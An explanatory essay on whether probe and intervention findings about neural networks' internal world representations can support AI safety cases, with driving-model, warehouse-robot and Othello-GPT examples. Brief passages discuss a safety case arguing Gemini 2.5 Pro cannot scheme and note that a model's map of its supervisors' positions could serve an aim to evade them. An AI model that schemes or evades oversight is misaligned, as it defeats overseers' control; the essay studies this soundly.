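# Can findings about an AI model's internal picture of the world count as evidence in a safety case?

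## What does a safety case ask of its evidence?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and in the last few years AI developers and government institutes have started drafting them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers have also found that they can often read facts about the world, such as the state of a game board or a location, from the internal activity of a neural network, the kind of learned program that underlies these models. If engineers can see that a model has an accurate internal picture of its surroundings, they seem to have a reason to expect it to behave sensibly. Whether that reason is good enough for a safety case depends on the standards safety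 engineers apply to evidence.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The definition above is close to one in a UK Defence Standard that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as much cited. The words about use and setting matter. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, never software on its own, because the hazards lie in the environment where the machine operates. Much of the vocabulary here comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers on critical software and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

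A case has three ingredients, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, define as follows. Claims are statements about some property of the system, its design or its environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence up to the top claim, and each step needs a written justification. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives an example small enough to fit on three lines:

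- **Claim:** the system is acceptably reliable (it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand).
- **Argument:** if the code has no errors of the kind that static analysis can detect, the system is acceptably reliable.
- **Evidence:** static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, found no errors.

A real safety case contains many such steps, splitting a broad safety claim into narrower ones until each rests on something that somebody observed. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, the narrower claims must together entail the broader one. If they only "strongly suggest" it, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing. Other safety engineers accept looser steps, and even the method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), permits them where nothing better is possible. The strict rule is still useful because whoever writes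 the case must state the missing claim, and others can then challenge it.

### Defeaters

Goodenough's three lines make a good example because they are easy to attack. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of a case, and Goodenough sorts defeaters by the part they challenge. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim is false, such as a fault that makes the system fail too often. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because an engineer ran the tool wrongly or left out some of the code. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges the inference from it to the claim. For example, even a flawless static analysis cannot find timing errors, a confusing user interface or a mistake in the requirements that the code correctly implements.

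The rules for handling these doubts put the burden on the people who wrote the case. Under the scheme in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), anyone may attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates the doubt, that part counts as unsupported, and so does everything that rests on it, up to the top claim. If the engineers refute the doubt, the original argument stands. If they find it sound, they have to change the argument and possibly the system. They may also openly accept the doubt as a residual risk if it is small enough. By the standard in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case has failed if a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it.

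Outsiders have now done this to a safety case for a frontier AI model. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that a scheming model would need the stealth of a top human, since ordinary oversight stops ordinary people from doing severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a report by six outside reviewers, gives two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. Both incidents required only access to a privileged system and a failure of the usual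 checks, not stealth. They don't prove that Gemini was dangerous, but they do mean the premise needs to be revised.

### Accurate evidence and relevant evidence

Evidence can be accurate without supporting the claim it is cited for. Goodenough separates the trustworthiness of evidence from its relevance. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction by asking for two claims where most people would write one: a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is, and one about "something useful", which describes what it means for safety. Inferring the second claim from the first requires a theory, which needs its own support.

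Their best illustration comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft and had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot, the fuel system 1.55 and the engine 1.11. The counts were accurate, but they measured damage only in planes that had survived, and the question was which damage brought planes down. They showed that a plane can take many hits to the fuselage and still get home. Most planes with badly damaged engines had not come back to be counted, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the areas with the fewest holes rather than the fuselage, which had seemed the obvious choice.

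The DeepMind reviewers found this kind of mismatch in the safety case they reviewed. The case cited published work for the claim that a model needs at least "basic" situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. In the reviewers' reading, those sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not where the threshold lies. The mistake is common enough that *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to record defeaters, lists a mismatch in scope between evidence and claim as an example of a reason to raise one.

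Relevance also includes a requirement from the *Assurance 2.0* manifesto that evidence discriminate between a claim and its negation. If a garage issues a clean brake certificate to every car, whether its brakes are good or bad, the certificate gives customers no information about their brakes.

### From Windscale to frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues describe this as a shift from compliance to goals. The regulator sets the level of safety required, and the operator, who knows the plant, has to argue that the plant meets it. Other industries followed after their own disasters. The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell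 Tower fire of 2017. Aviation also uses safety cases, alongside detailed certification standards.

A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan pointed out that a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues concede that critics have a point in saying there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation. Industries adopted them largely because they seemed sensible.

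Safety cases first took in learned components with robots and cars. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, start from what the whole vehicle must do. When it is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. They then turn this into something an engineer can check in the model, which is whether each box the detector draws is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. Because they derived this check from the hazard, it is clear from the start what the evidence has to show.

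Safety cases came to frontier AI later than to other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the interest to 2024, when AI safety researchers borrowed the idea because of its record in industry and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think part of the original idea was lost when it was adapted to AI. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and flight tests are one check among many. People writing safety cases for frontier AI, they say, mostly examine a finished model and argue that it is safe because nobody has found it doing anything bad. This criticism also bears on evidence from model internals, since researchers usually collect it after a model has been trained.

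In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described such cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects weak cases to end up as a stamp of approval.

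### Two attitudes to learned components

How useful a finding about a model's internals could be to an assessor depends a good deal on the assessor's starting point. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two perspectives. From the dependability perspective, engineers need near-complete understanding of how a critical component works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Nobody has that understanding of a learned component, so engineers trust it as little as they can. They surround it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour while it runs and step in when it goes wrong, and they rest the safety case mainly on the guards. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers can gain some assurance in the learned component directly, through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and examination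 of the model itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as the ends of a spectrum, and a system's position on it depends on how much "credit" its safety case takes for the good behaviour of the learned parts. They stay near the dependability end, but cannot stay at the very end, because a guard on a self-driving car needs the locations of other vehicles and usually needs a learned component to detect them. So even a cautious design relies on some learned model of the world.

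Evidence from inside a network doesn't fit neatly into either approach. A safety case that relies on it takes credit for a learned component, as the trustworthiness approach does. But the evidence also offers an understanding of how the component works, and the dependability side's main complaint is that this understanding is missing. Engineers on either side could use such evidence if it were good enough.

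### Why testing alone falls short

Bloomfield and Rushby use figures from civil aviation to argue that testing alone is not enough. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. That life is between a hundred million and a billion flights of about ninety minutes each, so the failure rate must be no more than about one per billion hours.

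Suppose engineers test a system for *n* hours and see no failure. With no other evidence, the best forecast is an even chance of getting through another *n* hours. (One way to get this figure is to treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving a further *m* hours is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*.) So just to reach even odds of a billion hours without failure, the engineers would have to test for a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, they would still need more than a century. Any claim of one failure in a billion demands faces the same obstacle. The calculation also overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that somebody recognises every failure, and that the future will resemble the past.

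Aircraft can be certified because their engineers have examined the design and construction and are confident that few or no critical faults remain. A modest amount of testing then supports a much stronger conclusion than it would alone. Bloomfield and Rushby think learned models cannot currently be understood this well, so assessors have to rely on outside checks such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Bloomfield and Rushby write that these checks "deliver very low confidence".

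Knowledge of a model's internals might help to fill that gap, but it would not fill all of it, because an engineer can understand a component completely and still specify the wrong behavior for it. Bloomfield and Rushby also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the system matched its specification. The accidents came from requirements that missed a hazard, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

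### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. A language model works on text in short pieces called tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each token, often thousands of numbers long, which each layer revises. Nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers will stand for. A world representation is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some state of the world outside the network. For example, the activations might form one pattern when a traffic light is red and another when it is green.

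To look for such a pattern, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a chosen variable from the activations. They run the network on many inputs where the colour of the light is known, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for red and negative for green. Then they score the probe on inputs not used for fitting. If it scores well, the colour is decodable at that layer. But the probe is the researchers' addition, and the network itself may not use the information it reads. To find out, researchers carry out an intervention. They stop the computation partway, edit, remove or swap some activations, run the remaining layers, and measure how the output changes. If they replace the pattern for red with the pattern for green and a driving model pulls away from the lights, the model uses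 the representation.

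## Which safety claims could a finding about world representations support?

Safety engineers have a good reason to care whether a driving model represents the traffic light. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, start from the premise that any system that acts on the world needs a model of the relevant part of it, so that it can predict what will happen next before choosing what to do. For a simple controller, engineers write this model as differential equations and build only the resulting control rules into the product. A self-driving car has to build most of its model as it drives, including the positions of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. Separate software then uses the model to decide how to drive. A guard checks each decision by simulating it against the same model, so if the model leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that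 hits her. An assessor therefore needs to know that the model is accurate, but Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can guarantee this when the model comes from machine learning.

### Do language models have a world model?

They are harsher about language models. They write that a self-driving car may have a wrong model of the world, but a language model has "no world model at all" and is therefore completely unpredictable. They contrast a driving instructor, who needs a picture of what the pupil believes about the Highway Code, with a language model, which produces suitable words by statistical association. Yet in the same paper they grant that implicit models may emerge from training, which could explain language models' surprising abilities and irregular mistakes. They see the long-term task as building language models whose world models are explicit and checkable, whether the models infer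 them in training or developers impose them.

In the June 2025 revision of their longer report on the dependability perspective, Bloomfield and Rushby still call language models "model-free". They also still allow that implicit models may emerge, and their research agenda includes finding ways to assure them. In a footnote, they judge that work on finding concepts in a network's neurons still falls short of assurance. The term "model-free" is hard to defend as a description of what is inside capable networks, and makes most sense here as a judgment about what an assessor can check.

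Part of the trouble lies in the premise itself. For the claim that any system that interacts with the world needs a model of it, they cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem's "model" could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. They proved something stronger. Take an agent that can pursue goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success is always at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Then anyone who can watch the agent's choices can extract an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

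|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which alternative it pursues. Because the agent is competent, its choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of the probabilities. The longer the goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the model implicit in its behaviour must be.

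This result answers the objection that a capable agent could do without a world model, but it supports a safety case less than it seems to. Suppose that after a certain move a person steps into a robot's path one time in a thousand, and that the robot handles goals of 101 sub-goals with *δ* = 0.1. The formula then allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a robot whose implicit model put the probability at zero would still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent need not learn rare transitions, yet safety engineers worry most about rare events. The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, which a robot in a building full of shelves cannot do. Finally, the proof shows that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

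*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model with provably useful properties must be symbolic AI or conventional software, not a neural network. Anyone who takes that view will want to replace a learned representation, however well researchers understand it.

### Four kinds of claim

If an assessor is willing to look inside the network, the value of a finding depends on what the safety case is meant to establish. A competence claim is that the system tracks the hazard it has to respond to, such as a person in front of a vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument about models concerns this sort of claim, for which an accurate representation counts in the system's favour.

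A knowledge claim is a claim that a model internally represents a fact that its answer contradicts. For example, a maintenance assistant might report that a brake test passed while a probe reads "failed" from its activations. Engineers would learn from this finding that the false report didn't come from ignorance, so better sensor data would not fix it.

A claim about situational awareness is about how well the model understands its own circumstances, especially whether it can tell a test from real use. Showing that the model represents the outside world accurately does not settle such a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the possibility that a system models the world accurately but misunderstands its own role in it.

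Finally, an absence claim is a claim that the model lacks something, such as a dangerous objective. The evidence is usually a search that found nothing, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the objective if the model had one.

The same finding can support one of these claims and weaken another. Suppose engineers discover that a robot's network forms one pattern of activations in the company's test hall and a different one in customers' buildings. This supports the claim that the network represents its surroundings accurately. But if all the stopping tests took place in the test hall, the finding is also an undercutting defeater for every one of them, because the robot might behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro understands its own situation well would count against Google DeepMind's safety case for it, which rested on the model's *inability*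 to scheme.

The probe result for the maintenance assistant supports the claim that the assistant can detect a failed brake, but undermines the claim that its reports are honest. Similarly, a precise internal map of where the supervisors are standing is useful to a robot that has to avoid them, but worrying if the robot may have an aim they would want to stop. A finding that a model has an accurate picture of the world is therefore not evidence for safety until the person making the safety case says which claim it is meant to support.

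### The argument for a warehouse robot

Competence is the most favourable case, so it makes a fair test. Suppose a company wants to run a robot that carries goods through a warehouse where people also walk. The claim is that the robot will stop before it hits a person in its path. A neural network turns camera images into motor commands, and engineers have found a representation of "person in the path" in its activations. To get from the finding to the claim they need six steps:

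1. A probe can read "there is a person in the path" from the activations.
2. The network computed this, and the input did not simply hand it over.
3. The network uses it: when engineers change the representation, the motor commands change as its content predicts.
4. This holds across the operational domain, meaning every aisle, light level, kind of clothing and posture that the claim covers.
5. Using the representation prevents the collision.
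6. All of this is true of the version of the network that runs on the deployed robots.

Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold. If the warehouse's tracking system feeds everybody's position to the robot, a probe will find those positions in the activations even if the network has learned nothing about people. The network may compute the variable without using it. It may represent people who are standing but not someone kneeling to scan a box. A software update may also change the behaviour after the engineers have finished. In *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark that pairs safe scenes with matched unsafe ones, robot models given further training on only safe tasks got better at those tasks but also carried out more hazardous actions in the unsafe scenes.

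Researchers who study representations have worked mostly on the first three steps. Step 5 gets less attention, perhaps because it seems obvious that a robot will stop if it detects a person and the detection affects its motors.

### Detecting a person and failing to stop

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the car had been detecting her for several seconds before it hit her.

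In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure under controlled conditions in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. A probe on the model's visual activations distinguished the two kinds of scene with an AUROC of 0.998. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, and the model failed in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres ahead.

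A car might correct a bad plan while driving and avoid a crash, so the model was also tested in a second simulator, where it replanned continually while a car ahead came to a stop. In 24 of these scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the car. It slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with a run in which the other car drove on, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes.

Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of an unsafe action. The network may not represent the hazard, the planner may be unable to produce a safe response, or information about the hazard may have too little influence on the plan. The probe made the first explanation unlikely. To test the second, they left the network's weights unchanged and added a term to the planning process. They supplied the obstacle's exact position, and the term pushed each path towards stopping short of it. Collisions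 in the 24 scenes fell to zero. In the paired scenes, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent, and all the remaining failures came at 8 metres, where there was sometimes no room to stop. The planner could therefore brake, which leaves the third explanation, that information about the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

The plan depended mostly on the car's own recent motion. When the researchers removed that input, the planned distance along the road shifted roughly ten times as much as when they blanked the cameras. The model's written reasoning had even less effect on the plan. Turning a stopped vehicle side-on raised the share of written traces that called for a stop from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. The researchers found a similar mismatch in Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words.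 It often described the stopped vehicle, but chose to slow or stop in 12 per cent of cases whether or not the vehicle was there.

All the hazards were simulated, so these experiments give no crash rate for real roads, but they do show why step 5 has to be separate from step 3. The obstacle changed Alpamayo's plan in the right direction, which would have satisfied an engineer who checked only for that. Cercola and colleagues changed the scene rather than the activations, so they do not claim that the model used the particular pattern their probe read. Even if a model does use information about a hazard, stopping in time also depends on how much its plan changes and how soon.

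At a speed *v* of 2 metres per second and a braking rate *a* of 1 metre per second squared, the warehouse robot needs *v*²/2*a* = 2 metres to stop, plus another metre if the brakes take half a second to engage. With that delay, if the network first responds when the person is 2.5 metres away, the robot will still be moving at 1 metre per second when it reaches her. So the safety case needs to include how far away the person is when the representation appears and how hard the robot then brakes, neither of which a probe score measures.

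The real system most like the warehouse robot is OmniVLA, a model that steers mobile robots. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) digitally replaced the pedestrians in footage of pavements with objects in the same positions. Probes could tell people from objects, and could predict an approaching near-collision with a modest accuracy of about 74 per cent. But the model treated people and objects alike. The size of its detour depended on how strongly the person or object stood out from the background, so a worker in dark overalls beside dark shelving might get less room than one in a bright vest.

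They then retrained the model in two stages, and the first showed that a model can use the distinction between people and objects without becoming safer. That stage trained the model to give people more room than objects. Its score on matched pairs of scenes rose from 53 to 96 per cent, so its behaviour now depended on the distinction. But near-collisions, counted as frames with less than 0.6 metres of clearance, rose from 2,460 to 2,580 out of 4,902. The count fell to 334 only after the second stage, which trained the model to slow down or stop when the recording showed danger about a second ahead.

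*Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) reports what looks like the same gap in three models that control robot arms, though the evidence is weaker. Vo and Phung showed the models videos of household robots causing harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire. The models' activations changed sharply when the harm appeared, and in most settings the first action still moved the gripper towards the danger. But when Vo and Phung controlled for motion and changes in appearance, the internal response shrank to about a third of its size, so much of it may have had nothing to do with harm. They also gave every frame the same instruction, to complete the household task, and did not compare the models' actions with those in calm scenes. These results therefore do not show that the models recognised danger and carried on regardless.

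Engineers could check whether a robot's predicted future fits the action it is about to take, but a match would not establish that the action is safe. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) finds that such agreement is associated with success in models that predict both the future and the action. However, some failed attempts in which little moved also looked consistent. A robot could also pass the check if it predicted an empty aisle and drove into it while someone was there.

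The probe results could still help researchers locate the fault. Ordinary evaluation gave little sign of it, because few situations in the recorded road scenes called for braking and only 2.5 per cent of Alpamayo's plans ran into an object. The probe showed that the information was present, so researchers could look for the fault between perception and planning rather than starting with better cameras. In a safety case, the probe is therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for ruling one out.

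A developer could also use the representation without relying on the network to act on it. Cercola and colleagues replaced the exact obstacle positions in their braking term with estimates read from the model's own activations. At sites not used to train the probes, this cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent with exact positions. The probes stopped working when moved unchanged to the other simulator. With such a design, step 3 of the warehouse robot's argument would no longer depend on what the network does with "person in the path", because a separate component would read it and apply the brakes. The safety case would depend on the accuracy of the probe and the design of the brake, which engineers know how to examine.

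A guard that reads the network's own activations comes closer to the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. But they also want the checker to be diverse, meaning that it should not share the weaknesses of what it checks, and this guard shares the network's blind spots. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the related point that better calibration cannot make a model detect a hazard it has no way to represent. If the network has no representation of a person lying on the warehouse floor, this guard will not trigger a stop either.

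## How do researchers show that a network represents the state of the world?

A layer of a large network can hold thousands of numbers, and a flexible enough tool can extract almost any variable from them. So anyone who claims in a safety case that a network represents a person in its path also has to specify what would make that claim false. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model, in terms that experiments can test, as a world representation that meets certain conditions.

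### Two routes to a floor plan

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is a real living room. The observation function *α* is the step in which a camera turns the state of the room into an image. The network is split at some layer into a first stage *f*₁, which computes activations from the image, and a second stage *f*₂, which computes motor commands from the activations. *M* is a much simpler description of the room, namely the robot's position on a floor plan.

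There are two routes from the room to the floor plan. Somebody who can see the room can mark the robot's position directly, a function they call *φ*. Alternatively, the camera takes its picture, the first stage computes activations, and a function *g* reads a position from them. The network contains the world model *M* if both routes give the same answer for every state *w* of the room:

*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))).

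Real networks satisfy this definition only approximately, and how closely they need to satisfy it depends on the purpose. The definition covers only the present state of the world, so a network can meet it without predicting the effects of actions. It also concerns internals rather than behaviour, so a program that looked up every tic-tac-toe position in a table would play perfectly without having a model of the game in this sense. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a world model can be found in the choices of any sufficiently competent agent.

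The function *g* has to be simple, or nearly every network would pass. As long as the first stage has not destroyed the information in the image, a complicated *g* could work out the robot's position by itself. The two routes would then agree even if the first stage had not worked out the position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require researchers to fix a class of simple functions in advance, usually linear ones. They also restrict *φ*, typically to descriptions that a person can understand and label, because otherwise researchers could call whatever *g* produced a model of the world.

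A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. This requirement, step 2 of the warehouse argument, matters because inputs can contain more information than they seem to. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that 2*n* + 1 successive readings from one sensor are usually enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of a system with *n* variables. A network trained to predict the sensor might therefore seem to have discovered the hidden system when the readings already contained it.

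A world model is "emergent" if reading it from the network's output takes a more complex function than reading it from the middle layers. If developers train a network to report a position, its middle layers should be expected to represent that position. Emergence matters more to scientists than to assessors, because a robot that represents people is no less safe if its training forced it to do so.

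A world model is "causal" if it predicts some aspect of what the network goes on to do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron's activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, so *g* needed only that number as input. When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at one, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at zero, it wrote negative text. The neuron influences the tone of the text without determining the next character.

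Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers can at best hope to find a "local" world model in general-purpose systems, one that works only for some inputs. That would be a problem for a safety case, which has to cover a whole operational domain.

### Training and scoring a probe

In most experiments *g* is a linear probe, like the one for the traffic light. When the target is a number such as latitude, researchers choose the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

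Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w·h*ᵢ − *b*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖².

The first term is the probe's squared error on the training examples, where *y*ᵢ is the correct answer for the activations *h*ᵢ. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in those examples. To read a category, the probe computes a weighted sum for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

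Researchers usually report the share of test examples the probe gets right when it predicts categories, and *R*² when it predicts numbers. *R*² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe has an *R*² of 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average has an *R*² of 0.

The split between training and test examples needs care. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed for the locations of buildings in New York City and kept all the buildings of each airport or university on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe could have located a test building through its association with neighbouring buildings in the training set.

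### When 95 per cent means little

Suppose the warehouse engineers take 10,000 frames from 200 short video clips. In half the clips a person is in the robot's path throughout, and in the other half nobody is. The engineers train a probe on 8,000 frames chosen at random, and it classifies 95 per cent of the remaining 2,000 correctly. But nearly every clip has frames in both sets, so the probe could have memorised the answer for each clip and recognised the clip by its shelves and lighting.

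To find out, the engineers toss a coin for each clip, label all its frames "heads" or "tails", and train a new probe on the same activations. Nothing in the images predicts the coin toss, so the probe can succeed only by recognising clips. It scores 93 per cent, so the original probe's 95 per cent is hardly any evidence that the network represents people. If the engineers test the original probe on new clips, which it can't have memorised, its score might drop to 70 per cent.

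*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check and called the gap between the two scores selectivity. Hewitt and Liang tested it on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and the control task gave every distinct word a random label. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2. The larger probe was slightly more accurate, but its score was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Researchers still use the check. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines decodability as the real score minus the control score.

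Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy only for the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. Control scores therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe, and a low score doesn't prove that the probe can't memorise.

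Some shortcuts also survive a test on new clips. If motion sensors switch on the lights whenever somebody enters an aisle, frames with people will be brighter in every clip. To detect this, engineers can train a classifier on a simple summary of the raw input, such as average brightness, and compare the scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score from such a summary the floor and the best possible score from the full input the ceiling. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

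(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If predicting from brightness alone scores 93 per cent and the maximum is 100, a probe that scores 95 gains 2 of the 7 possible percentage points, or about 29 per cent of the possible improvement.

Garg found a similar published case. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94 to 98 per cent. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the answers were visible in the text. Garg notes that the probes' scores therefore cannot establish that the chatbot has a picture of its user, though it may still have one.

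One remedy is to test a probe on data where the shortcut no longer works. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On statements comparing two numbers, Garg's text classifier was 97 to 99 per cent accurate, almost as good as a probe could be. But when Garg trained the classifier on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, no better than guessing, while the published probes still scored 97 per cent.

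A probe's score also needs to be compared with the ceiling. In an experiment with small networks that combined the results of noisy studies, Garg changed the data so that the inputs revealed less. The probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the network was still extracting about the same share of the available information. If the same thing happened in a dark aisle, the engineers would know to improve the lights or the camera rather than the network, but the robot would still miss people until they did.

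Researchers can also test a probe on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Random weights scramble the information in the input without destroying it, so this probe often does better than guessing. Training can account only for how much better a probe does on the trained network than on the untrained one.

### Othello

The best-known use of these methods is a study of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the position from that list requires keeping track of the flips.

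Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move in 20 million random games of Othello. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, and its training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorising, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

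The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, only slightly better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. The network seemed to represent the board, but not in a form that a linear function could read.

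Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first linear probes on Othello-GPT did poorly because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and its activations represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The same pattern therefore means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot switch the pattern's meaning depending on whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for colours. Researchers who relied only on the first linear probes would have missed this representation.

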